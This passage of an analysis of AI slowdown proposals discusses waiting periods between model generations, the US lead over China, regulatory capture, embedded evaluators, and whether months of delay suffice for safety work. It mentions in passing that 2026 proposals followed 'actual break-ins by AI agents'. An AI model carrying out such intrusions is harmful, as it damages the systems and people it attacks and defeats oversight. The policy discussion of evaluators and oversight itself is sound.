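A waiting period adds more time than a single training delay. For example, suppose each generation requires eight months of research at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company can use it. During a two-month wait, research continues at the old speed.

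| Generation | Arrival with no wait | Arrival with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| 3 | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| 4 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

The delay grows because each model starts to help later, which makes the next model late, and the next model's own wait is then added. This is probably why the simulated delay is longer for white-collar work, the later milestone. By then, each day of waiting has produced a delay of 1.7 to 2 days.

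The wait also makes the most difference when progress is fastest. In the example, the time between the third and fourth generations doubles from one month to two. A safety response that takes two months would then be one generation late instead of two.

A one-off delay does not accumulate. If the first generation in the example arrives a month late while research on the second continues, the second and all later generations arrive half a month late. In the simulation, a six-week delay adds only two or three days. One likely reason is that pretraining is only one source of progress, and the company can improve its methods and existing models during the delay.

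The six weeks can help safety even if they delay future capabilities only slightly, because Anthropic can use them to secure its systems before a stronger model exists. Similarly, a review like METR's 67-day one would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### Competition with China

The most common objection is that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei shares this concern, and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between 29% and 83% of that lead.

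Amodei proposes slowing down only as much as the lead over China allows, while using export controls to preserve that lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

Delaying a release may also slow the companies behind the leader. They can learn from a released model's design and features, and they can train models on its answers (distillation). Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from released models. If the leader delays a release by four months but continues its research, the follower loses two months and the leader's internal lead grows by two. If the leader delays training by four months, the follower still loses two months, so the lead shrinks by two months instead of four.

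The share of one half is invented, and a follower that relies on its own research would lose less. Delaying only the release protects the lead better than delaying training, but it does less about the risks inside the company, because the leader still has an increasingly powerful model that few outsiders have tested.

Neither government welcomed the September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back, Alberto reports. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and signed an agreement with AI companies on policing their own models, but neither limits the pace of development.

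Verification would be hard even if both governments wanted a deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that the United States did not set up its agency for on-site nuclear inspections until 1988, after decades of arms negotiations. The letter's request for technical tools makes sense because governments would need them before they could rely on an agreement.

### Rules that favour large companies

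Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep out competitors. The Blaze opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than new ones. It adds that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated.

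The argument about costs is stronger against Amodei's proposals for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one. It is weaker against a waiting period, which mainly affects companies with the strongest models. A new company without such a model loses nothing until it catches up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

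The GPT-2 case shows that delays can turn out to be unnecessary. But OpenAI was worried about possible misuse of a text generator, whereas the 2026 proposals followed actual break-ins by AI agents.

Other critics ask why companies need the US government to stop work they could stop themselves. Both companies have shown that they can pause alone for a few weeks. OpenAI argues that during a longer pause, a company acting alone cannot know whether its rivals are slowing down too.

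### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Companies can also weaken or drop voluntary commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, Axios reports. Its new 14-day wait is an experiment that it could also end.

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by checking what companies do. Mowshowitz welcomes them but says companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could define a risk report tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming it.

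A company that can withdraw evaluators' access may do so when that access is most needed. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's proposal noted that a company might cooperate while the findings caused it little trouble, then restrict evaluators once the findings threatened to delay training. They suggested copying bank supervision, where the law gives examiners a right of access.

One commenter estimated that the United States would need four to six years to take such a law from first draft to enforceable rule, or 11 to 17 model generations at 130 days each. The Dodd-Frank banking law took about 15 months even after a global financial crisis. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government, without any specific law, already holds back models it considers a security risk. The longer estimate is a reason to draft the legislation now, since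 the next serious incident may create the political will to pass it.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A waiting period would bar a new model from capability research but could still allow it to do safety research. That exception is valuable because automated safety researchers need capable models, but it is also a loophole. Preference training improved both safety and usefulness, so a company could describe similar work as safety research and continue it during the wait.

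A ban on all AI research with the new model would be easier to check, but it would take away safety researchers' best tool. A cap on computing power would also be harder to check if it exempted safety work. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish any methods they develop under the exemption, although that would help their competitors.

The start of the wait is also hard to define, because companies keep training models after the first usable version and could argue about when training ended. A commenter raised this problem with an AI Futures Project option that would allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up during the nine months without feedback from real use. Amodei's wait is shorter and does not prevent release, so the second problem would be smaller.

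### Whether a few months are enough

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by serious negotiations for an international slowdown. If those failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

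Lifland also prefers capping research computing power to blocking individual models until developers show that the models are safe. The science of risk assessment is still too weak to avoid disputes about when to block a model, though Lifland thinks governments should have the power to do so.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

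Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, citing AI's benefits, competition with authoritarian states, and a belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's essay doesn't explain this belief, and asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included every country.

The main disagreement is over how much serial safety work remains. If it takes a year or two, as Amodei's September essay suggests, the United States might do much of it without giving up its whole lead. If it takes many years, no unilateral delay is long enough. Even by Amodei's estimate, the proposed waiting period is too short. Its delay of 3.5 to 5 months is 15% to 42% of the time needed, so the agency would have to lengthen the wait or combine it with other limits.
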